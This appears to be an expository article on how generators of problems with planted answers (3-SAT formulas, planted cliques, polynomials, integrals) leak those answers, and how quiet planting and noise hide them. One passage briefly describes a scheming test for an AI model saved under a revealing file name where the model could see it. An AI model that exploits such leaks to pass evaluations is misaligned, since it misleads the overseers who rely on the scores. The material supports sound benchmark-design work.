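# How problem generators give away planted answers, and how to detect it

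## Planted answers and the ways they leak

A planted answer is one that somebody chooses first and then builds a problem around. In the simplest case, someone multiplies two prime numbers and shares only the product, so that person already knows the factors while everyone else has to search for them. Researchers plant answers in logical formulas, networks, equations, database queries and puzzles, mostly to test or train solvers. A solver here is anything that takes a problem and returns an answer, such as a classical search program, a quantum device or a neural network.

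An instance is one concrete problem from a family, such as one formula or one graph, and a generator is a program that produces instances with known answers. Building an instance around a planted answer can leave traces of that answer in the instance. A solver that uses these traces gets the right answer without solving the problem, so its score measures the wrong ability.

### Why build a problem from its answer

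Grading a solver requires a way to check its answers. Sometimes an answer is easy to check even when the problem is hard to solve. For example, one multiplication confirms a proposed pair of factors. But there is generally no such easy check for a claim that a route is the shortest possible or that a formula has no solution. *Benchmarking Adiabatic Quantum Optimization for Complex Network Analysis* (2016) describes this difficulty in tests of quantum hardware. Within thirty minutes, classical programs found the best solution to every instance run on the hardware in that study, which gave the researchers answers to compare against. When classical programs can't find the best solution, planting a known answer in the problem provides the comparison instead.

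Randomly drawn instances also lack a known answer. In satisfiability (SAT), an instance is a formula over variables that can be true or false. The formula consists of clauses, each a short list of conditions of which at least one must hold, and the solver looks for an assignment of truth values that satisfies every clause. Random formulas can be any size and can be very hard, but Hen (2026) points out in *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* that there is no known solution to check the solver's output against. Hen's generator plants one. It picks two primes, writes out their binary multiplication as clauses and fixes the output bits to the known product, so that any satisfying assignment encodes a factorisation. Hen ran two leading SAT solvers on primes of up to 27 bits. Median running time roughly doubled with each added bit and reached about 10,000 seconds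 at 27 bits, while knowing the right answer still took only one multiplication.

Known answers matter even more when a model trains on easy problems and has to work on hard ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses training AI agents on tasks that people can supervise and relying on the skills to carry over to research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can't evaluate performance on those harder tasks directly, so they have to predict it. Planted problems let researchers measure how well skills carry over, because the problems can get harder while grading stays exact.

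Measurements on other kinds of problem disagree so far. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the past results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty bins. When they trained models on one bin at a time, the gains on other bins were limited and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before training. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that after training on 802 small instances, models improved on larger ones under every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning. A leak would spoil such an experiment, because a rule that gets the answer from a trace may work on large instances as well as small ones, and the result would look just like successful generalisation.

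### Forward and backward generation

Forward generation draws a problem first and computes its answer with a solver, while backward generation draws the answer first and derives a problem from it. The terms come from *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), in which Lample and Charton trained a neural network to integrate functions. For forward generation, they drew a random function and had a computer algebra system integrate it. For backward generation, they differentiated a random function, using the derivative as the problem and the original function as its answer. The backward method is attractive because differentiation is mechanical, while integration is not.

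Forward generation takes solver time and yields only problems the solver can solve. A forward dataset of integrals holds only functions that the algebra system could integrate, so no test drawn from it includes a problem beyond that system's ability. Solver time alone can rule the method out. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, wanted millions of labelled examples of an NP-hard problem (a problem at least as hard as SAT, with no known fast method that works on every instance) and judged it infeasible to label them all with an exact solver. Backward generation avoids both drawbacks, and people who make training data for language models use it today. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two directions and lists keeping difficult problems in the data as an advantage of the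 backward one.

Generating problems backward from their answers gives up control over which problems come out. Integrating x³ sin x is a routine exercise for a calculus student, but a backward generator will hardly ever produce it, because it would have to draw −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x by chance, with every coefficient right. Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target, are skewed in a different way. The standard generator draws a random arithmetic expression and keeps it if its value is a whole number from 1 to 99. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) notes that a plain sum of four numbers arises in many equivalent orders and so turns up too often, and that the filter on the target distorts the mix further. The paper's own generator fixes the pattern of the expression first and then looks for numbers that fit.

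Careful design cannot remove every bias of this sort. Yehuda and colleagues proved that any fast generator that outputs correctly labeled instances of an NP-hard yes/no problem must draw them from an easier sub-problem, unless NP = coNP, which complexity theorists widely doubt. Rerunning the generator with the same random choices reproduces the instance and its label, so the list of choices is a short proof of the label, whether "yes" or "no". An NP-hard problem has short proofs of both kinds only if NP = coNP. The easier sub-problem can still be hard. Questions about the prime factors of a number also have short proofs for both answers, yet the running times of Hen's solvers doubled with every added bit.

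### Leaks, shortcuts and the instances one would get without planting

A leak is a property that an instance has because of how it was generated and that carries information about its answer. A shortcut is a rule that uses a leak to give right answers without solving the problem. If a generator makes its solvable instances shorter than its unsolvable ones, length is the leak, and "answer yes when the instance is short" is the shortcut.

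Finding a leak usually means comparing planted instances with instances generated without planting. The latter come from the reference distribution, which statisticians call the null distribution. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) describes this comparison for random graphs. In the reference distribution, a separate coin flip decides whether each pair of vertices is joined by an edge. To sample from the planted distribution, one generates a graph the same way, then picks k vertices and joins every pair among them to form a clique. Detection means deciding whether an instance contains a planted answer, and recovery means finding that answer, which here is the k vertices.

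Detection has an exact standard of success. Let P be the planted distribution, Q the reference distribution, and t a test that outputs 1 for "planted" and 0 for "not planted". The two error rates add up to

Pr_P(t = 0) + Pr_Q(t = 1).

A detection test is scored by the sum of its false positive and false negative rates, so a coin flip scores 1. Detection is strong if this sum tends to 0 as the instances grow, and weak if it stays below 1 by a fixed margin. Recovering the planted answer can be harder than detecting it. For example, when a planted group is somewhat denser than the rest of the graph but not a full clique, there are settings in which counting the edges is enough to detect the group but no known fast method can locate it.

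Planting can go wrong in three ways, which call for different remedies. The worst is an instance that reveals the answer itself, because scores on it are then meaningless. *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols* (Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "patch" planting, which joins many small solved problems into a large one. Direct inspection may reveal where the small problems were joined, and so reveal the solution.

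An instance may instead reveal only a yes/no label, as in the example where the lengths gave it away. This inflates scores only on yes/no questions, so a tester can expose it by asking for the solution and checking it. Other cases fall in between. For the planted family in *Benchmarking Adiabatic Quantum Optimization for Complex Network Analysis*, a fast algorithm computes how good the best solution is, but not necessarily the solution itself.

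Finally, planting can make an instance easier without revealing anything obvious. Mandrà and colleagues warn that it may smooth the landscape a search program has to cross, or introduce extra solutions. The common way to plant an assignment in a SAT formula is to draw random clauses and discard those the assignment violates. According to *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), local search, which starts from a guess and repairs it one variable at a time, typically finds the resulting formulas easy. The solver reaches these solutions by ordinary search, but it shouldn't be expected to perform as well on formulas without a planted answer.

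### The channels

The traces recur across very different problems, and most of them travel through one of four channels.

- Counts and degrees: planting a clique adds edges, so the graph has too many of them, and members of the clique have too many neighbours.
- Clause patterns: discarding violated clauses leaves a formula biased towards the planted assignment, as *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) recounts.
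- Sizes and lengths: for integrals, Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, observe that forward generation tends to give short problems with long answers, and backward generation the reverse.
- Quirks of writing: the order of the variables, the name of a file or a factor that failed to cancel can each point to the answer.

Quirks of ordering, naming and leftover factors are the hardest to foresee, because they depend on details that nobody thinks of as part of the problem. In computer algebra, several groups trained models to choose which of the six possible variable orderings lets a certain algorithm run best on problems in three variables. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, report that one ordering is the right choice far more often than the other five in the usual dataset,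 and that the work they review from before 2023 overlooked this. Nobody had planted those answers, but a model that always chose that ordering would still look skilled. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a naming leak in which an AI agent writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and saves it under a file name containing the word "scheming", where the model under test can see it. In a generator of stable dynamical systems, the builders had to redesign one step so that it would not leave a telltale denominator.

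Shuffling, the obvious fix for leaks through ordering and naming, does not always work. Mandrà and colleagues note that randomly renumbering the variables in patch-planted instances hides the layout from a human reader, but programs that look for clusters may still find the patches.

### Reading the roots of a polynomial

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, explain the danger of backward generation with a small example. The task is to find the roots of a polynomial, the values of X at which it equals zero. Choose the roots 3, 5 and 7 and build

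P(X) = 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7).

The factor X² + 1 is never zero for a real number and only adds bulk. A model that trains on polynomials in this form will learn to copy the roots from the brackets. Multiplying out gives

P(X) = 2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210,

which, in the words of Alfarano and colleagues, "offers no clues".

For a solver that can only copy, that is true: none of the three roots appears among the coefficients. For a solver that can do a little arithmetic it is not. Halve the polynomial and suppose that an integer r is a root. Then

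r(r⁴ − 15r³ + 72r² − 120r + 71) = 105,

so r divides 105. A negative r would make every term of the polynomial negative, so r is one of 1, 3, 5, 7, 15, 21, 35 and 105. One further evaluation settles the matter. At X = 1 the halved polynomial equals −96, which rules out 1 itself. For any polynomial with integer coefficients, r − 1 divides the difference between its values at r and at 1, so r − 1 must divide 96. That removes 15, 21, 35 and 105 and leaves 3, 5 and 7.

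Whether this counts as a leak is debatable. The divisor rule holds for every polynomial with integer coefficients and is an ordinary solving method. But it solves the problem here only because the generator chose whole numbers as roots, which a polynomial with random coefficients would seldom have. Because the brackets are expanded, a solver has to do a few lines of arithmetic instead of copying the answer. This hardly makes the problem harder for a computer algebra system, which factors such polynomials routinely.

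The same holds for problems that look much harder. In XORSAT, a relative of SAT, each constraint fixes whether the number of true variables in some group is odd or even. Local search does badly on these instances, but Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, finds the solutions directly. Mandrà and colleagues point out that shuffling the variables does not prevent this.

Classical information theory cannot make this distinction because it ignores how much computation an observer needs to extract information. The factored and expanded polynomials determine each other, so they carry the same information about the roots. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead defines information relative to the observer's computing power. Under this definition, computation can create information, and the expanded polynomial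 contains information about the roots only for a solver that can factor it.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2019), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, recall Russell Impagliazzo's observation that a generator can draw instances together with their answers and defeat every fast solver exactly if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) put it informally in *Average-Case Complexity*, intractable to invert on random inputs. Given such a function, a generator can pick a random input, publish the output as the problem and keep the input as the answer. Conversely, a hard generator is a one-way function from its random choices to its instances, since anyone who could recover suitable choices from an instance could rerun the generator with them and read off the answer. Mandrà and colleagues use cryptography in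 practice, building their instances from an encryption scheme whose private key protects the planted solution.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Even if they do, the guarantee covers only fast solvers, because a solver with unlimited time can try every random choice the generator might have made. Whether a planted answer leaks therefore depends on what the solver can compute.

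## Planted 3-SAT: counting literals reveals the assignment

In 3-SAT, every clause contains exactly three literals, each a variable or its negation. For instance, the clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) holds if x₁ is true, x₂ is false or x₃ is true. Whether a random 3-SAT formula has a solution depends mostly on its clause density, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Nearly every large formula has a solution below a density of about 4.27, and almost none does above it. Solvers take longest on formulas close to this threshold.

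People who test incomplete solvers need hard formulas that are known to have a solution. An incomplete solver, such as local search, can find a satisfying assignment but cannot prove that none exists. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2005) point out in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* that when such a solver finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the solver was too weak or the formula had no solution. A complete solver could filter out the unsatisfiable formulas first, but only when the formulas are small. Near the threshold, the two leading complete solvers they tried could not handle formulas with about 1,000 variables, while the incomplete solvers ran on formulas with 10,000.

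Planting a solution avoids the problem. The naive generator picks a random assignment A and discards every random clause that A violates. This biases the remaining clauses in a way that can be detected by counting literals.

### Why four literals in seven agree with A

Three variables allow eight sign patterns, since each variable can appear plain or negated. Exactly one of the eight makes all three literals false under A, and the naive generator never uses it. Of the other seven, three have one true literal, three have two and one has three. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 true literals out of 21, so a literal agrees with A with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2.

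Majority vote turns this bias into a solver. For each variable, it counts the plain and the negated occurrences and picks the value that makes most of them true. At clause density r, a variable occurs about 3r times. The occurrences that agree with A lead by 3r/7 on average, and this lead has a standard deviation of about √(3r). If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of variables that majority vote gets right is therefore roughly

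Φ(√(3r) / 7).

At density 4.2, a variable occurs 12.6 times on average. The expected lead is 1.8 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the vote sets about 69% of the variables correctly. At density 50, a variable occurs 150 times on average, the expected lead is 21 with a standard deviation of 12, and the vote sets about 96% correctly. Adding clauses makes these formulas easier because each one gives a little more evidence about A.

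For the vote to get every variable right, the density has to grow with the logarithm of the number of variables. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 variables need a density of about 300. *Planted Random 3SAT with a Small Fraction of 1-Clauses* (Arbitman, 2012) describes full recovery at logarithmic density as well known. At a fixed density, the vote usually leaves some clauses violated, but its assignment can still be close enough for a local repair procedure to satisfy the rest.

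A significance test can detect the imbalance without knowing A, because too many variables appear clearly more often with one sign than the other. A neural solver trained on such formulas could learn to count literals instead of searching for an assignment.

### Formulas with many solutions come up more often

The naive generator also distorts which formulas appear. Suppose there are n variables, m clauses and M possible triples of variables. The generator picks each assignment with probability 1/2ⁿ, and then picks each clause that the assignment satisfies with probability 1/(7M). A given formula F can arise from any of its solutions, so adding up over all of them gives

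P(F) = s(F) / (2ⁿ (7M)ᵐ),

where s(F) is the number of solutions. A formula with a thousand solutions is a thousand times as likely to appear as a formula of the same size with only one.

Most of the extra solutions lie close to A. Achlioptas and colleagues computed the expected number of solutions that agree with A on a fraction α of the variables. Apart from slowly growing factors, it is f(α)ⁿ, where for 3-SAT

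f(α) = [1 / (α^α (1 − α)^(1−α))] · [1 − (1 − α³)/7]^r.

The first factor reflects how many assignments have that overlap with A and peaks at α = 1/2. The second is the chance that such an assignment satisfies the clauses, which rises steadily with α. Their product therefore peaks above 1/2. A random starting guess agrees with A on about half the variables, so solutions are more common closer to A, and local search tends to move that way.

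How much of this counts as a leak depends on the reference distribution. Random formulas above the threshold almost never have solutions, so a fairer comparison is with random formulas that happen to be satisfiable. According to Arbitman, the planted and the satisfiable formulas are statistically close once the density is of order log n, because a satisfiable formula then usually has just one solution. At such densities an unplanted satisfiable formula shows the same 4/7 bias, and majority vote is a fair way to solve it. But near the threshold, Achlioptas and colleagues report that WalkSAT (a widely used local search program) solves naively planted formulas much more easily than satisfiable formulas filtered from random ones.

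### Hiding the opposite assignment as well

The first repair in this line of work, by Achlioptas and colleagues, plants two solutions, A and its complement, which gives every variable the opposite value. The complement violates exactly those clauses whose literals are all true under A, so the generator discards these too. Six sign patterns remain, three with one true literal under A and three with two. A literal now agrees with A exactly half the time, so majority vote does no better than guessing.

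The expected number of solutions also becomes symmetric around α = 1/2. For 3-SAT, it peaks there at densities up to about 3.5, so a random starting guess doesn't show which direction to search.

How much the repair matters depends on the solver. In tests with 1,000 to 3,000 variables and densities from 20 to 60, the complete solver zChaff made between a hundred and a hundred thousand times fewer decisions on naively planted formulas than on random formulas or formulas with two hidden assignments. Formulas with two hidden assignments were almost as hard for it as random formulas, which have no solution at those densities. Satz, another complete solver, needed similar effort on all three kinds, within a factor of five. It always tries the value "false" first, so the literal counts don't influence that choice.

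WalkSAT starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a random violated clause and flips one of its variables, sometimes a random one and sometimes the one whose flip breaks the fewest other clauses. With 10,000 variables, its running times on formulas with two hidden assignments matched those on random formulas up to density 4.1. Near 4.2, a hundred million flips were no longer enough to solve them. Starting WalkSAT from an assignment that agreed with A on 75% of the variables made the formulas about as easy as naively planted ones.

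Achlioptas and colleagues also measured how the median number of flips grows with the number of variables, n, at density 4.25. It grew roughly as n^1.3 for naive planting, and as n^2.7 or n^2.8 for formulas with two hidden assignments and for random formulas. Doubling n thus multiplied the work by about 2.5 in the naive case and by about 7 in the other two. Growth was polynomial in all three cases, but the formulas with two hidden assignments did scale like random ones.

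These formulas can still be easy to solve at higher densities. Jia, Moore and Strain (2007) note in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that WalkSAT takes only polynomial time on them at density 5.5. Once a few variables happen to agree with one of the two hidden assignments, their neighbours start to agree with it too. This can happen because each of the six allowed patterns has one or two true literals, so two literals from the same clause have opposite truth values two times out of three. A single literal carries no information about A, but a variable with the right value gives a hint about every variable that shares a clause with it.

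### Weighting clauses by their number of true literals

Jia and colleagues went back to a single hidden assignment, A, and changed how often each kind of clause appears. Their generator picks each sign pattern with probability proportional to q^t, where t is the number of literals A makes true (from 1 to 3) and q is a constant. Setting q = 1 gives the naive generator. A smaller q makes clauses with several true literals rarer, which lowers the share of literals that agree with A.

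The balance point is easy to find. A clause with t true literals has 3 − t false ones, a surplus of 2t − 3. Weighting the three kinds of clause by their number of patterns and by q^t, the total surplus is

3q · (−1) + 3q² · (+1) + q³ · (+3) = 3q(q² + q − 1).

This is zero when q² + q = 1, so q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At that value, 57% of clauses have one true literal, 35% have two and 7% have three, and exactly half of all literals agree with A.

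The same calculation describes WalkSAT's first moves. From a random starting assignment, every clause is equally likely to be violated. If WalkSAT flips a random variable in a violated clause, that variable moves to its value in A exactly when its literal is true under A. This happens 57% of the time with naive planting, so the search drifts towards A from the first step. It happens half the time at q = 0.618, so there is no drift. Jia and colleagues note that the argument covers only the early steps, fewer than about √n, before the search is likely to meet the same variable twice.

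When q is below 0.618, the drift reverses. Only 47% of literals agree with A at q = 0.5, and 42% at q = 0.3, so local search tends to move away from the hidden assignment. Jia and colleagues call these formulas deceptive. They are still fairly easy at low densities, because local search finds other solutions that agree with A on less than half the variables. Above a certain density, which is at most 5.6 for q = 0.5, only solutions near A remain, and local search spends exponentially long far from A.

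Their experiments fit this picture:

- **zChaff** found balanced formulas (q = 0.618) about as hard as random formulas of the same density, in tests with up to 300 variables. At density 5.5, deceptive formulas with q = 0.3 were somewhat harder still, while naively planted ones were much easier.
- **Survey propagation**, an incomplete solver that passes numerical messages between clauses and variables, failed on balanced formulas with 10,000 variables at density 4.25, just as it did on random formulas. With two hidden assignments it succeeded up to about 4.8, and with naive planting up to 5.6.
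- **WalkSAT** took exponential time at density 5.5 even on balanced formulas, and the growth became steeper as q fell. With q = 0.4 and only 200 variables, formulas above density 5 were already out of reach within a hundred million flips.

Against these solvers, q-weighting clearly works better than hiding two assignments. But a different solver could exploit the bias that makes deceptive formulas hard. If only 42% of literals agree with A, a solver can set each variable against the majority of its literals. By the majority-vote calculation above, this reversed vote recovers about 73% of the variables at q = 0.3 and density 5.5, while ordinary majority vote recovers about 72% on naively planted formulas of the same density. The deceptive formulas therefore leak slightly more about A than the naive ones do, even though their bias misleads the tested solvers. A solver trained on examples could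 learn to use that bias correctly.

*Generating Random SAT Instances* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reviews several later generators that refine the same idea. They tune the mix of clause types more finely to meet a "hardness condition" for local search. This condition requires that, around a random assignment, the expected number of satisfied clauses rises as the assignment moves away from the planted solution. For 3-SAT, this means that clauses must average fewer than 1.5 literals that are true under the planted solution, so any formula that meets the condition is vulnerable to the reversed vote.

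### Balanced literals can still leave unbalanced pairs

A planting that balances single literals may still show a bias in pairs. Two literals from the same clause match if they have the same truth value under A. One of the three pairs in a clause matches if the clause has one or two true literals, and all three match if it has none or three. The percentages below follow from the generators' definitions.

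| How clauses are drawn | Clauses with 0, 1, 2, 3 true literals (%) | Literals that agree with A (%) | Pairs that match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, no planting | 12.5, 37.5, 37.5, 12.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Naive planting | 0, 42.9, 42.9, 14.3 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| A and its complement | 0, 50, 50, 0 | 50 | 33.3 |
| q = 0.618 | 0, 57.3, 35.4, 7.3 | 50 | 38.2 |
| q = 0.3 | 0, 75.2, 22.6, 2.3 | 42.4 | 34.8 |
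| Odd number of true literals | 0, 75, 0, 25 | 50 | 50 |

Hiding two assignments and choosing q = 0.618 both balance the literals, but they make the pairs more unbalanced than naive planting does.

A spectral algorithm can use such pairs. It records in a matrix how often literals occur together and computes an approximate assignment from the matrix's eigenvectors. Arbitman describes a 2003 algorithm by Abraham Flaxman that allows different probabilities for clauses with one, two and three true literals. It finds a solution with high probability if no clause with two or three true literals is more likely than a clause with one, and if the density exceeds some constant that depends on the mix. Both repairs meet the first condition, so neither stays hard as the number of clauses grows. This is consistent with the solver experiments, since the required constant may be well above the densities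 that Jia and colleagues tested.

*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* extends this observation to clauses of any length k with a scale called the distribution complexity, r. Each literal in a clause has the value +1 if it is true under A and −1 if it is false. For any set of positions in the clause, the product of the values is averaged over the clauses. If the average is zero, that set of positions gives no information of this kind. The distribution complexity r is the size of the smallest set whose average is not zero. Equivalently, it is the size of the smallest set of positions whose values do not look perfectly random.

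Naive planting has r = 1 because single literals reveal the assignment. The deceptive formulas also have r = 1. Hiding two assignments and choosing q = 0.618 both give r = 2. The last row of the table, where the number of true literals in each clause must be odd, has r = 3 because the truth values of any two literals are completely random and only the third depends on them.

Physicists introduced the term "quiet planting" for distributions that balance single literals, meaning those with r ≥ 2. Higher values of r extend the idea to degrees of quietness.

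### What statistical queries can and cannot find

The value of r determines how many clauses a large class of algorithms needs. These are the statistical query algorithms, which never look at individual clauses. Instead, they ask for the average of some function over the clause distribution and receive an approximate answer. If the true average is p, the answer may be any number within

max{1/t, √(p(1 − p)/t)}

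of p. This is roughly the error one would get by averaging over t random clauses, so t stands in for the number of clauses available.

Majority vote fits this description, because it only needs to know how often each variable appears with and without negation. The description also fits many sophisticated methods, including spectral algorithms, simulated annealing, expectation maximisation and most standard approaches to convex optimisation. A lower bound for statistical queries therefore covers many solvers.

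*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* proves such a bound without unproven assumptions. If each query returns an estimated average as above, an efficient algorithm needs t to be about n^r. If queries can sort a random clause into one of many categories, it needs about n^(r/2) clauses, and one algorithm finds the planted assignment with about that many. The lower bound holds even for detecting a planted assignment, not only for recovering it.

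If the clauses reveal only the parity of all k literals, then r = k and the barrier is n^(k/2) clauses. Far fewer clauses, about n log n, are enough to make the planted assignment the only solution. With 10,000 variables, n log n is roughly 92,000, while the barrier, ignoring constants and logarithms, is a million clauses for k = 3 and ten billion for k = 5. Between those two thresholds, the planted assignment is the only solution, but no efficient statistical query algorithm can find it.

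Known efficient algorithms for refutation, the task of proving that a random formula has no solution, also need about n^(k/2) clauses.

For r = 2 the barrier is only about n clauses, a roughly constant density, which fits with Flaxman's algorithm succeeding against the two earlier repairs. For r = 1 it drops to about √n clauses. Most variables then don't appear in the formula, but those that do are enough to produce an assignment that agrees with A noticeably more often than chance.

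### Planting many solutions quietly

Real problems often have several solutions, and some uses of planted formulas require several too. For example, Zhao and colleagues mention storing private records as the solutions of a hard formula. It is difficult to make clauses deceptive for several solutions at once, because on a variable where two solutions differ, every literal that disagrees with one agrees with the other. An earlier generator could therefore meet the hardness condition only for solutions that were fairly close together. Zhao and colleagues allow solutions that are further apart and repeatedly adjust the clauses to meet the condition as far as possible.

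In June 2026, *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* gave the first method for quietly planting more than two solutions with a proof of hardness for statistical queries. It first explains that earlier quiet generators could not do this because they draw a clause's variables and its sign pattern independently. Suppose a second solution B differs from A on k variables. For any sign pattern the generator uses, some clause will eventually have its literals that are true under A on variables where A and B differ, and its literals that are false under A on variables where they agree. Every literal in that clause is false under B, so B violates it. The complement of A avoids this problem only because it differs from A on every variable.

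The new method lets the sign pattern depend on which variables the clause contains. It relies on a binary linear code, a tool from error correction. A code with parameters [k, t, r] has t rows of k bits each, and any combination of the rows under bitwise addition, other than the empty one, contains at least r ones. The construction uses the code as follows:

1. Draw k variables at random for the clause.
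2. Use the first row of the code to mark some of the k positions. Require the number of true literals in those positions to be odd, or require it to be even, as judged by a reference assignment.
3. Choose between odd and even so that at least half of the planted solutions have an odd number of true literals there. An odd number cannot be zero, so these solutions satisfy the clause.
4. Move on to the next row and do the same for the solutions not yet covered.
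5. Draw the sign pattern at random from all patterns that meet these t requirements.

Each row covers at least half of the remaining solutions, so t rows are enough for up to 2^t − 1 solutions. Because every combination of rows involves at least r positions, any r − 1 positions still look completely random. For example, the [7, 4, 3] Hamming code allows 15 planted solutions in 7-SAT. Any two positions in a clause look random, and the barrier is about n^1.5 clauses. A code with a single row of k ones plants one solution through parity and raises the barrier to the full n^(k/2) clauses.

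More solutions therefore make the formula less quiet, but lowering r in proportion to k allows a number of solutions that grows exponentially with k. The user can also choose how far apart the solutions lie. The generator then flips the same random set of variables in all of them, which keeps the distances but prevents a solver from checking a known list. According to the paper, formulas made this way were among the hardest in a US defence research programme that tested solvers inspired by quantum computing.

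### Gaussian elimination still breaks parity

The statistical query bound has one exception. If every clause has an odd number of true literals under A, each clause also gives a linear equation mod 2. With true as 1 and false as 0, the clause (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) has x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ true literals. This number is odd, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is even. The equations form an XORSAT instance, which Gaussian elimination solves in polynomial time. Any solution satisfies every clause, because it makes an odd number of literals true in each, and therefore at least one.

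Elimination works here because it combines exact equations instead of averaging over clauses. Solving linear equations over a finite field is the only known problem on which statistical query algorithms do dramatically worse than general algorithms. Someone who knows how the generator works can therefore solve the quietest 3-SAT formulas almost at once. Formulas with many solutions planted through linear codes have the same weakness.

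Adding noise defends against this attack. The generator replaces a small share of the clauses with completely random ones, so some of the equations used in elimination are wrong. If 10% of the clauses are random, half of those will still have the right parity by chance, so about 5% of the equations will be wrong. The chance that 1,000 equations picked at random are all correct is then about 0.95^1000, or 5 × 10⁻²³. The noise changes the strength of the remaining signal but not r, so the n^(r/2) barrier remains.

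*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* conjectures that, with such noise, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the planting with substantially fewer clauses. The conjecture in an earlier version of the paper was meant to rule out elimination by excluding only distributions with a simple algebraic form. Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett disproved it with an algorithm that fixes some of the variables and then applies elimination to the rest. The current conjecture is unproven, so confidence in noisy parity rests on the statistical query bound and on the failure of known attacks.

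Noise also removes the guarantee that the formula has a known solution. A random 3-SAT clause has a one in eight chance of being false under A. With 10,000 variables, 42,000 clauses and 10% noise, A violates about 525 clauses, and the formula may have no solution. A tester can still compare a solver's result with the number of clauses that A satisfies, but can no longer expect the solver to satisfy them all. Discarding the violated clauses would restore the guarantee, but it would also bring back the bias of naive planting among the random clauses, and 50.7% of all literals would then agree with A.

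A 3-SAT generator that plants one solution A by choosing sign patterns independently of the variables must leave a bias in single literals or pairs, produce instances that Gaussian elimination solves, or give up the guarantee that A is a solution. Suppose it balances both single literals and pairs. Then all patterns with an even number of true literals must be equally likely, and so must all patterns with an odd number. The pattern with no true literals is even, and it can never occur if A satisfies every clause, so no other even pattern can occur either. Every clause then has an odd number of true literals under A, which gives a system of parity equations that elimination can solve.

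Longer clauses can hide the planted assignment better. The same paper gives a 4-SAT generator in which 3/8 of the clauses have one true literal, 3/8 have two, 1/8 have three and 1/8 have four. Single literals and pairs are both exactly balanced, so r = 3. The planted assignment satisfies every clause, and because both odd and even numbers of true literals occur, the clauses don't translate into exact equations. The barrier is about n^1.5 clauses. For 10,000 variables this is a density of about 100, ignoring logarithms, while random 4-SAT formulas stop having solutions at a density of about 10. Clauses of length k allow similar constructions with r = k − 1. These generators are a better choice than any of the 3-SAT generators for a tester who needs a guaranteed solution.

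### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method that also counts the solutions, and OpenAI published its own refutation. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* had assumed the hypothesis to show that formulas with very many solutions can be hard to tell from unsatisfiable ones, so that result has lost its support. The statistical query bounds still hold because they never relied on the hypothesis. The refutations have not made planted formulas easier in practice so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

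## Planted cliques: high degrees reveal the hidden group

Simple counting also exposes planted answers in graphs. In the planted clique problem, the generator flips a fair coin for each pair of n vertices to decide whether to connect them, then picks k vertices at random and connects them all to each other, forming a clique.

The largest clique in a random graph has about 2 log₂ n vertices, or about 27 for n = 10,000 (Kunisky and Mao, 2026, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*). A planted clique bigger than that is almost certainly the largest in the graph, so an exhaustive search would find it. That search takes about n^(log n) steps, so a fast solver has to rely on traces left by the planting.

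### Picking the highest degrees

The degree of a vertex is its number of neighbours. In a random graph with 10,000 vertices, degrees average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. Each member of a planted clique of k vertices is connected to all k − 1 other members, instead of the about half expected by chance, so planting raises its degree by about k/2.

With k = 800, members gain about 400 neighbours, or eight standard deviations. The lowest degree in the clique is typically around 5,250 and the highest degree outside it around 5,190, so picking the 800 vertices with the highest degrees recovers the clique exactly.

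Luděk Kučera pointed out in 1995 that high degrees reveal planted cliques of order √(n log n). Picking the highest-degree vertices recovers the clique when every member has a higher degree than every non-member, as Avrachenkov, Bobu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planted clique recovery in random geometric graphs*. The logarithm appears because the highest of n normally distributed values lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation here is √n/2. Since the lowest degree in the clique also falls below the clique's average, the clique size k has to be roughly 2.4√(n ln n), which is about 730 for n = 10,000.

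With k = 100, planting the clique raises its members' degrees by only 50, or one standard deviation. About 1,600 of the other 9,900 vertices have degrees at least as high as the average member's. The 100 vertices with the highest degrees include about nine members, compared with one in a random choice of 100, so degrees still give some information about the clique but no longer identify it.

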